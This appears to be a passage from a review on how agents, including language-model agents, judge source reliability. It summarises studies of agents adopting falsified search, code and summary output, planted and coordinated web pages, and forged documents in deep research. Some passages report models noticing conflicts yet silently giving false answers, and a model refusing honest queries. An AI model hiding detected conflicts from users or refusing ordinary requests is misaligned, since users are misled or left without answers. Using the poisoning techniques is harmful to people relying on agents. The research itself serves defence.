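An agent that chooses its own questions can also choose badly if its assumed reply rule is wrong, because it ranks questions by expected information gain, which it computes from that rule. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that relying on a wrong model can mean favoring experiments that look highly informative but yield less information than the model predicts.

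Suppose an agent must answer a yes-or-no question and considers both answers equally likely. It can ask a source that it believes is right 95% of the time but that is actually right 70% of the time, or it can run its own test, which it knows is right 80% of the time.

| | What the agent expects (bits) | What it could gain if it knew the true accuracy (bits) | What it gets on average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
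| Ask the source | 0.71 | 0.12 | −0.35 |
| Run its own test | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The agent loses 0.35 bits by asking the source, which leaves it 0.63 bits worse off than if it had run its own test. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, attribute this kind of double failure to the agent relying on its model both to choose what to ask and to interpret the result.

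An agent can have this problem even if its trust is correct on average. Suppose two sources are both right 70% of the time, but the agent thinks one is right 55% of the time and the other 85%. Its errors cancel out, but it always asks the source it rates at 85% and gains only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.12 if it had rated that source correctly. The more sources an agent can choose from, the more likely it is that the one that looks best does so because the agent has misjudged it. A dishonest source can exploit this by claiming to be very accurate.

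The reply also makes the agent less likely to check. Once the source has answered, the agent is 95% sure, and the expected gain from its own test drops from 0.28 bits to 0.06. If the test takes time or other resources, the agent may skip it. But if the reply was false, the test would improve the agent's accuracy by 1.05 bits on average.

An agent can't rely on its own uncertainty to detect a misleading reply, because the reply can make the agent more certain. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines the gain from a search result as the drop in a model's uncertainty, so a poisoned result counts as a loss only if it makes the model less certain.

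### Agents that can't stop watching noise

An overrated source attracts an agent because the agent expects to learn about the world from it, but agents that look for surprises are also attracted to pure noise. Researchers often reward a learning program for curiosity so that it explores even when it rarely achieves its goal. The noisy-television problem arises when this reward depends on how badly the program predicted what it would see next. The program then keeps watching a television that shows random static, because it never gets better at predicting the static.

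Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare several kinds of curiosity.

| What the agent seeks | What happens in front of the television |
|---|---|
| Large prediction errors | It gets stuck |
| Things it hasn't seen before | Random images keep looking new, so noise can dominate |
| Uncertainty that more data would reduce | It eventually leaves, but often only after a great many observations |
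| Improvement in its own predictions | It loses interest, because its predictions don't improve |

Hou and colleagues' own method belongs in the last row. One neural network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates the first network's error before its latest update. The reward is the difference between this estimate and the first network's current error. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is zero exactly when the program has gained no information about how its environment works. The method explored more of a simulated maze than earlier methods did and scored higher on Atari games.

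For the same reason, an agent that chooses questions by expected information gain avoids noisy sources, provided it recognizes the noise. If it believes a coin flip is 95% reliable, it will expect the flip to be informative and choose to consult it.

Seeking to improve its predictions doesn't protect an agent from a systematic liar, because the agent can get steadily better at predicting what a website will report without finding out whether the reports are true.

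### Choosing questions with a wrong model in mind

One remedy is to choose questions that would still be useful if the agent's model were somewhat wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice as a game against an opponent that can alter how the states and replies are related, within a limit that the agent sets. The best response has two parts. The agent ranks questions by a more cautious measure of information gain, and it gives each reply less weight when it updates:

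new belief ∝ prior × (likelihood)^α

Here α is between 0 and 1. At 1 this is Bayes' rule, and near 0 the agent barely reacts to replies.

With an α of 0.5, a reply from the source that the agent trusts at 95% makes the agent only 81% sure. If the source is right 70% of the time, the agent then gains 0.06 bits per reply instead of losing 0.35. But the agent still asks the source rather than running its own test, because the cautious measure discounts both and scores the source at 0.48 bits and the test at 0.15. The agent would choose the test only if it doubted the source more than the test, for instance by using an α of 0.25 for the source alone. The method reduces the damage from a misread reply, but the agent has to know where its model is least reliable.

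Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in two simulated experiments where the data were noisier than the model assumed. In one, an experimenter divides participants between two versions of, say, a web page to estimate how often each succeeds. The typical error fell from 0.106 with the standard method to 0.071 with the best setting of α. In the other, which estimated a straight line, the typical error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. Part of the improvement in the first experiment came from the gentler updating, since the error also fell when the experimenter divided participants at random.

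Barlas and colleagues' robust method gives less weight to replies that are far from what the agent expected. In one of their simulations, an agent had to find two hidden transmitters by measuring signal strength at places it chose. When some readings were corrupt, an agent using the standard method searched in the wrong places and found neither transmitter, while one using the robust method found both. Using the robust method both to choose measurements and to interpret them also worked better here than using it only to interpret them, so the choice of questions mattered too.

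This protection can hinder learning when the model is right. In a simulated drug study with only five measurements, the robust method learned more slowly than the standard one when the data were clean. An agent that discounts surprising replies before it has learned what to expect can also mistake good data for errors.

Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, focus on decisions rather than beliefs. For example, their agent might help a doctor choose a treatment when a reading such as cholesterol could be off by some amount. It looks for the treatment with the best worst-case result within that range, and requests the patient records that would help most to identify it. In their simulations, a standard method for choosing informative records made more accurate decisions than the robust method when the readings were right, but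 its decisions changed more often as data came in and performed worse when the readings shifted. The robust method did badly when the researchers made the range very wide, because it then favored treatments suited to extreme cases over those suited to likely ones.

### When an agent keeps asking useless questions

Language-model agents often repeat uninformative questions. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to a belief trap region, a set of beliefs that the agent can't leave once it enters and where it makes no progress on average.

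*Robust Information-Gain Control* explains how choosing questions by expected information gain can lead an agent into such a trap. A language model tracks its beliefs only roughly, and a small error can make a useless question look better than a useful one. The answer barely changes those beliefs, so the model makes the same mistake on the next turn. The proposed fix scores each question by its lowest information gain across all sets of beliefs within a certain distance of the model's estimate, then asks the question with the highest score. The estimate comes from the model's stated confidence levels, so the model needs no further training. In tests on several model families, agents that maximized ordinary information gain often fell into loops and solved almost nothing, while agents using the fix got stuck much less often.

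The fix allows for errors in the agent's beliefs about the world, but it may not correct a wrong belief about the source. In the earlier example, suppose the agent allows its belief in "yes" to be anywhere from 30% to 70%. At either end of that range, it expects to gain 0.62 bits from the source and 0.24 from its own test, so it still asks the source.

### Facing an answerer who may not cooperate

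An agent can also try to work out what kind of source it is dealing with while pursuing its main question. *Modeling Non-Cooperative Dialogue* (Sicilia, Maidment and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a guessing game in which a program asks yes-or-no questions to identify the object in a picture that another player has chosen. In this version of the game, the other player may be trying to mislead the program. At the end, the program must name the object and judge whether the other player was cooperating.

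Paid participants played the deceiver in 3,746 games. The program, which had learned the game from honest players, found the right object 19% of the time, compared with 52.3% for similar programs with cooperative partners. The games averaged about five questions, which left little chance to detect a contradiction.

Sicilia and colleagues argue that the program can concentrate on finding the object, without asking special questions to expose a deceiver, if the deceiver is good enough to succeed whatever the program asks. Better questions then raise the program's success rate only in games with honest players, which makes those games easier to tell apart from games with deceivers, where it keeps failing. The proof shows only that better questions lower an upper limit on the program's errors in spotting deceivers, which doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In experiments with simulated players, concentrating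 on finding the object consistently beat simpler strategies.

The simulated deceivers did better when they could take the whole conversation into account. Honest players in earlier research gained nothing from doing so, but a liar has to remember what it has already said.

### Control questions

A control question is one whose answer the agent already knows or can check. The agent learns about the source from the reply, but learns nothing new about the world. An agent that looks only for information about the world will therefore never ask one.

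The earlier website is equally likely to be right 95% or 45% of the time, so the agent starts with 70% trust in it. The table shows how much the agent gains from each real question after first asking some control questions.

| Control questions asked first | Average gain per real question (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.30 |
| Enough to be certain of the website's accuracy | 0.36 |

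Five control questions use up five queries, so they are worth asking only if the agent plans to ask at least nine questions in total. They are most useful with a source that the agent will consult often.

An agent with no known answers can still check a source's replies against its own test, but it needs more questions. An agent typically needs about 21 questions with known answers to establish, at odds of a thousand to one, that a source is right 70% of the time and not 95%. If it has only a test that is right 80% of the time, it needs about 120, because many of the disagreements come from errors in the test.

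Checking replies against one another is weaker still. It works in Ulam's game because the source can tell only a few lies, and those lies contradict its honest answers. A source without that limit can pick a false number at the start and answer every question as if that number were right. Its replies will never conflict, so the agent needs at least one fact from elsewhere to detect the lie.

Control questions backfire if the source can recognize them, because it can answer them truthfully and lie about the rest. The successful defenders in *Playing Along* did this when they guessed what an attacker already knew. In the website example, five correct answers raise the agent's trust from 70% to 94%. If the source lies on the next question, the agent loses 3.0 bits, compared with 0.7 if it had asked no control questions.

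The agent can avoid this by choosing which replies to check only after it has received them. If it checks one reply in ten at random, the source can't tell which lies will be checked, and the agent has a better than even chance of catching it by its seventh lie. But a source that needs only one lie still has a nine in ten chance of escaping detection, so the agent should check more often when more depends on the answer.

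## How often do language-model agents accept false replies?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents accepted false replies from 0% to more than 98% of the time. The rate depends on the model, how plausible the falsehood is, whether the agent also sees honest sources, and what the researchers count as accepting.

### False results from search, summaries and code

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models on three kinds of task. The agents answered 418 factual questions using web search, summarized papers and novels using reports from a second language model, and solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers falsified the output of all three tools. For a question about the German chancellor, for example, the search results named Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office.

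The adoption rate is the share of trials in which the agent's final answer contained the false content, counting only trials in which a tool had returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The table shows the results for plausible errors.

| Tool | Average adoption rate | Range across models | Average override rate |
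|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 41.1% to 83.4% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 22.5% to 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 4.9% to 60.4% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading the falsified search results. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided. When the code returned a wrong number, they accepted it on at least about half of the problems they could solve themselves.

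Agents also accepted less plausible errors. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. In a smaller test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted plausible search errors about half the time, and the override rate was between 33% and 40%. Newer models may do better.

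A high adoption rate doesn't by itself show that agents trust search too much. Six models that the researchers studied more closely answered 94% of the questions correctly with honest search results and about 53% from memory. Even if every false result led to a wrong answer, these models would answer more questions correctly by searching than from memory as long as fewer than about 44% of searches returned false results. The override rate is better evidence of too much trust, because it covers only questions where the agent already had a correct answer.

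The researchers also chose one false answer per question in advance, so searching again was unlikely to expose it. Within a task, the agent had no record of honest replies from the tool to weigh against the false one, so the experiment did not test whether models adjust their trust to such a record.

Errors did more damage in longer tasks. When agents answered questions about long documents using a second model's report, they adopted 94.7% of the false claims. In another test, agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. When both tools returned false results, the agents' accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

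### Noticing an error without reporting it

Agents sometimes noticed that something was wrong and gave the false answer anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the arithmetic trials where the models had adopted a false number. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of those trials and wrote out the correct number in 64% to 73%. But across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false search or code results warned the user. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the figure was 1.5%.

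The researchers then tried three extra instructions on six models: to compare the tool's output with what the agent already knew, to verify conflicts by using tools again, and to report conflicts to the user. Each cell gives the adoption rate for false results, followed by accuracy with honest ones.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
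| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Comparing helped most with search and summaries but lowered accuracy by three to four points when the results were honest. Verifying caused essentially no loss of accuracy, but agents still adopted 70% of false search results.

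Reliability labels had a similarly small effect. Labeling search results as low in reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%; with a high-reliability label, it was 74.9%. Adoption varied little between labels naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source. Yang and colleagues labeled only false results, so the test doesn't show whether a low rating would also make agents discard correct ones.

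Further training helped little. The largest improvement came from training Qwen3-30B to prefer responses that resisted a false search result, which lowered the model's adoption rate from 83.1% to 78.4% but also lowered its accuracy with honest results from 92.8% to 91.1%. Training on examples of successful answers reduced accuracy with honest results in all three models tested. Rewarding correct answers mostly preserved that accuracy, but adoption rose in two of the three models.

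Three of the models adopted false code output even though a simple classifier reading their internal activity could tell it from correct output almost perfectly. Adjusting that activity while the models wrote their answers generally reduced how often they adopted false output. At the strongest setting, though, all three also became less accurate when the output was correct.

### Does a tool's output carry special authority?

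Yang and colleagues tested whether agents accept a claim because a tool returned it or would accept it from any source. They gave six models the same false content as a tool's output, as information from the user, or as background text. For search results, the source made little difference, and the models adopted the false content 75% to 83% of the time. For code, they adopted the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool and 1.8% when it came from the user. The agents' access to tools also differed between these conditions, so some may have done the arithmetic themselves.

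*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three studies in which Claude Opus 5 had to give the color code of a made-up item or say that it didn't have enough information. In the first study, the model gave a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code was in a record returned by a tool, and in none of 22 when the code was in one of the model's own earlier messages. In a repeat four days later, it gave the false code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool record and none of 24 with its own message.

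The model evidently accepts a claim that doesn't come from a tool if the task presents the claim as material to use, even though the earlier results seemed to show that tools carry special authority. In the third study, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one from a tool and one in plain text, and to put both in the final message. The model adopted the false code from plain text in all 60 trials and from the tool in 57.

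Bronder also points out that the model had no evidence against the false code, so giving it may have been a sensible way to complete the task. Giving the code doesn't prove that the model believed it was correct.

In one version of the first study, the tool's record came with ten extra fields, including one that marked it as "unchecked". The model still gave the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was true, it gave the right code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The extra fields changed several things at once, so the "unchecked" label may not have caused the drop.

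In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false answer. Checking was free and always worked, which is rarely true on the web.

### When false pages compete with honest ones

Agents are harder to mislead when they also see honest sources. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models as agents that recommended products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of up to ten search results with pages promoting a particular brand, and counted the manipulation as successful only if the agent recommended that brand. Each model faced 264 manipulated cases and 44 clean ones.

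On average, the manipulation succeeded 13.4% of the time. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Text hidden from human readers almost never worked. A single page imitating an institution worked 14.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% for three pages that seemed to agree independently and 37.2% for three pages that cited one another.

The two most resistant models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched again and seems to have relied on its training data, which works for well-known products but would be a poor defense on a topic that the data barely covers.

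A success rate also misses changes that don't alter the final recommendation. Suppose an agent choosing between two answers lowers its probability for the right one from 95% to 55%. It loses 0.79 bits of accuracy but still gives the right answer, so the rate doesn't count it. The rate does count an agent that goes from 51% to 49%, because its answer changes, although it loses only 0.06 bits.

Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by having a judge model score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved toward the attacker's goal. With three pages that cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that didn't recommend the brand had still moved by at least 0.3 compared with the clean case. The score measures what the agent wrote, but its beliefs may have changed by more or less.

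Telling three of the more vulnerable models to scrutinize sources and cross-check claims reduced the attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers also ran these models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with nearly default settings. This protected DeepSeek and MiniMax somewhat, but the success rate of pages imitating an institution rose by 31.8 percentage points against Gemini.

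Agents that resist false pages can also be too suspicious of honest ones. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini answered ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw. With honest search results, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. Claude gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. When planted pages promoted an add-on that didn't exist, GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time, while Claude refused every time and so would get a perfect score on a test that used only false pages.

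### One false document in a long research task

Deep research agents run many searches before writing a long report, which gives them more chances to find evidence against a false claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects them in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using 100 research tasks. They ran two open-source research programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each, and added false documents to the pages the agents could find. They counted a report as accepting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

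Adding a false document raised the share of reports that reached the false conclusion from 0% in the control to 54.7%. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses stricter controls, replacing the false passage with a true and relevant one, a true but irrelevant one, a false one about another question, or meaningless filler. This helps separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of adding any text.

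The research agents accepted the documents' conclusions even though their underlying models could recognize the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, each with access to search, had all judged false when checking them individually. Three of those models then ran the agents.

The document's timing made the largest difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document appeared before the research began, 44.2% when it appeared during the research, and 85.5% when it appeared just before the agent wrote its report. When the document appears early, later searches can still contradict the false conclusion or push it out of the report.

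The document's style also affected how often agents adopted its false claim. They did so in 61.0% of reports when the document was styled as a research paper, 53.0% for blog posts, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the paper to a low-authority institution reduced its rate to 46.2%. The agents were therefore selective, but they relied on signs of quality that a deceiver can copy.

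Adding more false documents had little effect on these agents. Adoption peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. Other experiments found a stronger effect:

| Experiment | One false source | More false sources |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, open-source programs | 54.7% | 61.0% with three |
| Zhu and colleagues, Gemini Deep Research | 27% | 54% with three |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, pages that seem to agree independently | 39% | 77% with three |

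In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents that read ten search results accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one result supported it, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more did. Additional sources may matter most when the agent has a reason to doubt the first. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, had to choose an unfamiliar brand over known ones. Repeating the same page didn't help persuade them, so they responded to apparent agreement between different sources.

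Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow, where 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The first, a prompt telling the agent to treat what it found as unverified until other evidence supported it, reduced adoption to between 37% and 57%. The second, another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Using both reduced adoption to as little as 15% for one model, but left it at 62% for Intern-S1-Pro, higher than with either defense alone. The checking agent searched the same pages as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as support. The figures don't show how many true conclusions the defenses removed.

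### Telling the agent what to distrust

Defenses work much better when someone gives the agent the right information about a source. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models whether to include a document from a search in a summary for the user. All 60 documents were misleading, on topics such as charity fraud, health and finance. The models accepted between 61.7% and 98.3% of them. They accepted fake charity appeals almost every time.

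Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table gives averages across the 19 models.

| Added information | Documents passed on |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Fact-check | 39% |
| Warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

Larger models weren't consistently better at using this information. Claude Sonnet 4 passed on fewer documents than the larger Claude Opus 4 in all four conditions.

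These figures show what an agent could do with a fact-checker that is always right, but Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems correctly judge only 60% to 65% of real claims. Because every document was misleading, the test also can't show how many honest documents the agents would have rejected after a mistaken warning. Passing a document on is a weaker form of acceptance than endorsing its claims, which partly explains the high acceptance rates without a warning.

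Warnings about known attacks can also go out of date, because attackers can change their methods. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker that revised its forged documents over three rounds, based on which earlier ones had worked. The attacker targeted search agents using five models as they answered questions that required combining several facts. In some tests, the agents received a description of the attacker's current methods.

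Wang and colleagues counted two kinds of success for the attacker. Either the agent used the forged document as evidence, or it noticed a contradiction that it couldn't resolve and refused to answer. They also counted a correct answer as accurate only if the forgery had played no part in the agent's reasoning. These are the first-round averages across the five models and three sets of questions, calculated from their results:

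| | Accurate answers | Used the forgery | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82% | – | – |
| Attack, no warning | 20% | 27% | 48% |
| Attack, with warning | 33% | 17% | 44% |

The warning made agents less likely to believe the forgery but didn't restore most of the lost accuracy. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's adoption of forgeries fell from 24% to 7%, but its refusals rose from 65% to 82% and its accuracy stayed at 11%. Judged by adoption rate alone, this looks like a success, even though the user still got no answer. The benefit varied widely. On the same questions, the warning raised GLM-5.1's accuracy from 30% to 82%.

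Across the three rounds, when the warnings were up to date, the adapting attacks succeeded in one of the two ways 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 37.5% for an existing attack that didn't adapt. Standard filters that looked for suspicious keywords or unnatural wording gave almost no protection, because the forgeries read like ordinary text. The comparison of defenses covered only attacked searches, so it doesn't show whether the warnings made agents doubt honest pages.

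### What happens on the live web

All these experiments put the false content where the agent would see it, but outside the laboratory a search tool has to find the page first. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, foods and places, and published a post about each on three public websites. They asked ten AI search tools three questions about each topic every day for a week.

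Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the posts and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. Invented material on nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one response, some of it on the first day. The results varied greatly by tool. DeepSeek never cited the posts, and Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four tools searching the English-language web picked up one invented concept, but mostly not the other topics. The posts had an unusual advantage because they described things that didn't exist, so there were no honest pages about them.

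On real topics, a planted comment has to compete with other content, but search tools read sites where anyone can post. According to 404 Media, researchers at Cornell found that deep research agents cited user-generated content in about half of all queries.

The company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands, to measure how often shoppers encounter false pages that no researcher planted. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky websites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that included one, and warned against it in only 9%.

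In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent only 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that named Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a made-up championship. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Gizmodo found that Google's and ChatGPT's answers changed after the story appeared, but correcting a claim that has made the news is much easier than detecting one that nobody has noticed.

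Chatbots have even repeated claims from sources openly labeled as false. Researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published papers about it, some of which began by stating that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots still presented the condition as real, NDTV reported, and a genuine medical study cited the papers. According to Smithsonian magazine, the citations suggest that some scientists hadn't read the papers.

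A false page can also mislead an expert who is checking carefully. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), the investigative journalist Justin Elliott writes that he was finishing a story when Google's AI answers seemed to reveal something major that his reporting had missed. The information came from a real company's fictional website, which presented the company as a multinational oil storage business. The website's phone numbers also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office.

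## How well do people and language models calibrate their trust?

People can usually learn whether a source is helping or misleading them if they can check its replies. But they start out too trusting, and they don't correct enough for the biases they notice. Language models vary more. The best model in one 2026 test made nearly perfect decisions about when to rely on a partner, while two much smaller models tended to favor answers from a source that researchers had described as always wrong.

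### Learning about the facts and the source together

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked people to imagine living on a planet with two rival policies, blue and green. In each round, the two policies were equally likely to be the better one. A news station showed how many of its five experts endorsed blue, and participants stated how confident they were that blue was better. They spent 28 rounds with each of four stations and had to work out for themselves how each behaved. The last two columns of the table follow from Bayes' rule.

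| Station | Each expert endorses blue when blue is better | Each expert endorses blue when green is better | Correct belief in blue after a 3–2 vote for blue | Information per report (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.61 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% | 0.61 |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% | 19% | 0.53 |

In the first experiment, 123 people saw which policy was better after every round. They learned to believe the reverse of what the opposite station reported, and by the end their accuracy with it almost matched their accuracy with the helpful one. They continued to give the random station a little weight. Few detected the blue bias. After a 3–2 vote for blue from the biased station, participants' average confidence in blue was close to 50%, although such a narrow vote from that station is good evidence for green.

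The researchers' model learns about the source and the world together, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues' learner does. It interprets each report by averaging over the habits the station might have (the percentages in the table), and revises its beliefs about those habits when feedback arrives:

P(habits | report, feedback) ∝ P(habits) × Σ P(report | policy, habits) × P(feedback | policy)

The sum is over the two policies. If the feedback reveals which policy was better, only one term remains, and the model counts endorsements in two tallies, one for rounds when blue was better and one for rounds when green was. If the feedback is uncertain, the model weights both possibilities by how likely they are.

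A second experiment, with 111 people, tested this harder case. Instead of the answer, participants saw the votes of five independent experts, each right 75% of the time. At first they believed the opposite station and did worse than guessing. By the second half of their rounds with it, they were only as accurate as guessing. On average, they didn't detect the blue bias at all. A simulated ideal learner with no initial opinion about the stations did almost as well with the uncertain feedback as with the full answers, so the votes contained enough information to expose the stations, but people didn't extract it.

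Schulz and colleagues fitted their model to each person's answers and found that people began by assuming stations were helpful. On average, people acted as if each expert was right 60% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second. Someone who assumes 68% and sees the opposite station vote 4–1 for blue becomes about 91% sure of blue, when the correct figure is 4%. The model has nine adjustable settings per person, so a good fit doesn't prove that people reason this way, but people's early answers show the same initial trust even without the model.

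Schulz and colleagues point out that this assumption is usually sensible, because most of the information people encounter is true. A dishonest new source also relies on it. In the first experiment, people lowered their opinion of a station at least as quickly as they raised it. Some also separated trust from usefulness, giving the opposite station the lowest trust ratings of the four but rating it higher for improving their decisions.

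### Learning from a source known to be worthless

*Disinformation elicits learning biases* describes an experiment in which researchers told people how honest their sources were. In the main study, 204 participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw the true result. Instead, one of three computerized sources reported it, with a star rating that showed whether that source told the truth 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. The researchers quizzed participants on these figures before the task and paid them according to the true results.

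Participants should have ignored the 50% source, since its reports were pure noise, but a reported win from it made them more likely to choose the same machine again. This effect was about a sixth as large as for the fully truthful source, and it lowered their accuracy.

They also reacted more strongly to the truthful source than an ideal Bayesian learner would. This overreaction was greatest when the previous report about the same two machines had come from a less reliable source. The researchers suggest that true information stands out more among lies. A source could exploit this by surrounding a well-sourced but unrepresentative fact with obvious falsehoods.

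People learned from the wins that both unreliable sources reported, but showed no clear sign of learning from the reported losses. A habit of repeating choices could explain part of this pattern, although simulations of that habit didn't reproduce all of it. If people do discount bad news from doubtful sources but still learn from the good news, a source needs less credibility to influence them with good news than with bad.

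The evidence that people learn from worthless reports is mixed. The researchers found no such effect in an earlier study with 104 participants. Those participants saw one pair of machines at a time, compared with three in the main study, which may have made it easier to remember which reports to ignore. The instructions also described the worst source as lying half the time, without explaining that this made its reports no better than a coin flip.

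Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran a comparable test on two small language models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. They gave the models four-option questions with a hint that favored one option, and stated how often the source of the hint was right. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested option by:

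3r / (1 − r)

A hint with a stated accuracy of 25% should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 1, which means it should have no effect, and a less accurate hint should count against the option. Qwen and Gemma both moved toward the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by about 360, but it typically multiplied them by only 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

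The models also followed hints from sources with no claim to expertise. When the prompt said "My dog thinks the answer is" followed by an option, the odds of that option typically rose at least sevenfold, enough to take it from 25% to 71%. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the odds still typically rose, enough to take the option from 25% to 34%. Yet both models moved away from an option if a professor said it was wrong. They could use evidence against an answer when the prompt stated it directly, but they didn't infer such evidence from a source's poor record.

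One possible cause is training that rewards a model for agreeing with suggestions. Guo and colleagues gave a tiny model equal rewards for following an informative source and a useless one, and it learned to follow both. They couldn't check whether such training had caused the same behavior in Qwen and Gemma. Their method needs hundreds of answers per question, so they didn't test larger models.

People in the main slot-machine study and both small models gave some weight to a source even though they had information that it was no better than chance. The tasks in the two experiments are too different to show whether the people or the models made the larger error.

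### Correcting for a known bias

A biased source can be as useful as an honest one to someone who knows the size of the bias. If a bathroom scale always shows ten kilos too many, its owner can subtract ten. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, tested whether people fully correct for such biases.

In one experiment, 200 participants managed an imaginary art gallery and chose which of two paintings to sell. An agency then estimated the selling price. Some agencies' estimates were $3 too high on average, some were $3 too low, and some were unbiased. For the first 24 rounds with each pair of agencies, participants also saw the true price, so they could work out the biases. In the next 48 rounds, they saw only the estimates, but the true prices still determined their bonus.

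The researchers inferred from participants' choices how much they adjusted each estimate, compared with an estimate from an unbiased agency. Participants should have subtracted $3 from high estimates and added $3 to low ones, but they subtracted only $1.90 and added only $0.95.

Correcting only partly for bias can lead people to choose the wrong painting. Suppose an agency that exaggerates estimates the price of a painting that sells for $20, and an agency that guesses too low estimates the price of one that sells for $23. After partly correcting for these biases, people would value the $20 painting at $21.10 and the $23 painting at $20.95. An exaggerating source can therefore gain even from people who know that it exaggerates. The experiment used only one size of bias, so it doesn't show whether people correct for a larger bias by the same proportion.

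Participants also tended to judge an unbiased agency as biased in the opposite direction from the biased agency it appeared with. In a short conference paper with the same title, Moran, Vidal-Perez and Dolan (2025) add that this happened only after the rounds without true prices. A source that exaggerates could thus make an honest competitor look too negative if nobody can check either one.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues also found that participants earned less because they put learning about the agencies' biases ahead of learning about the paintings.

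### Turning evidence about a partner into decisions

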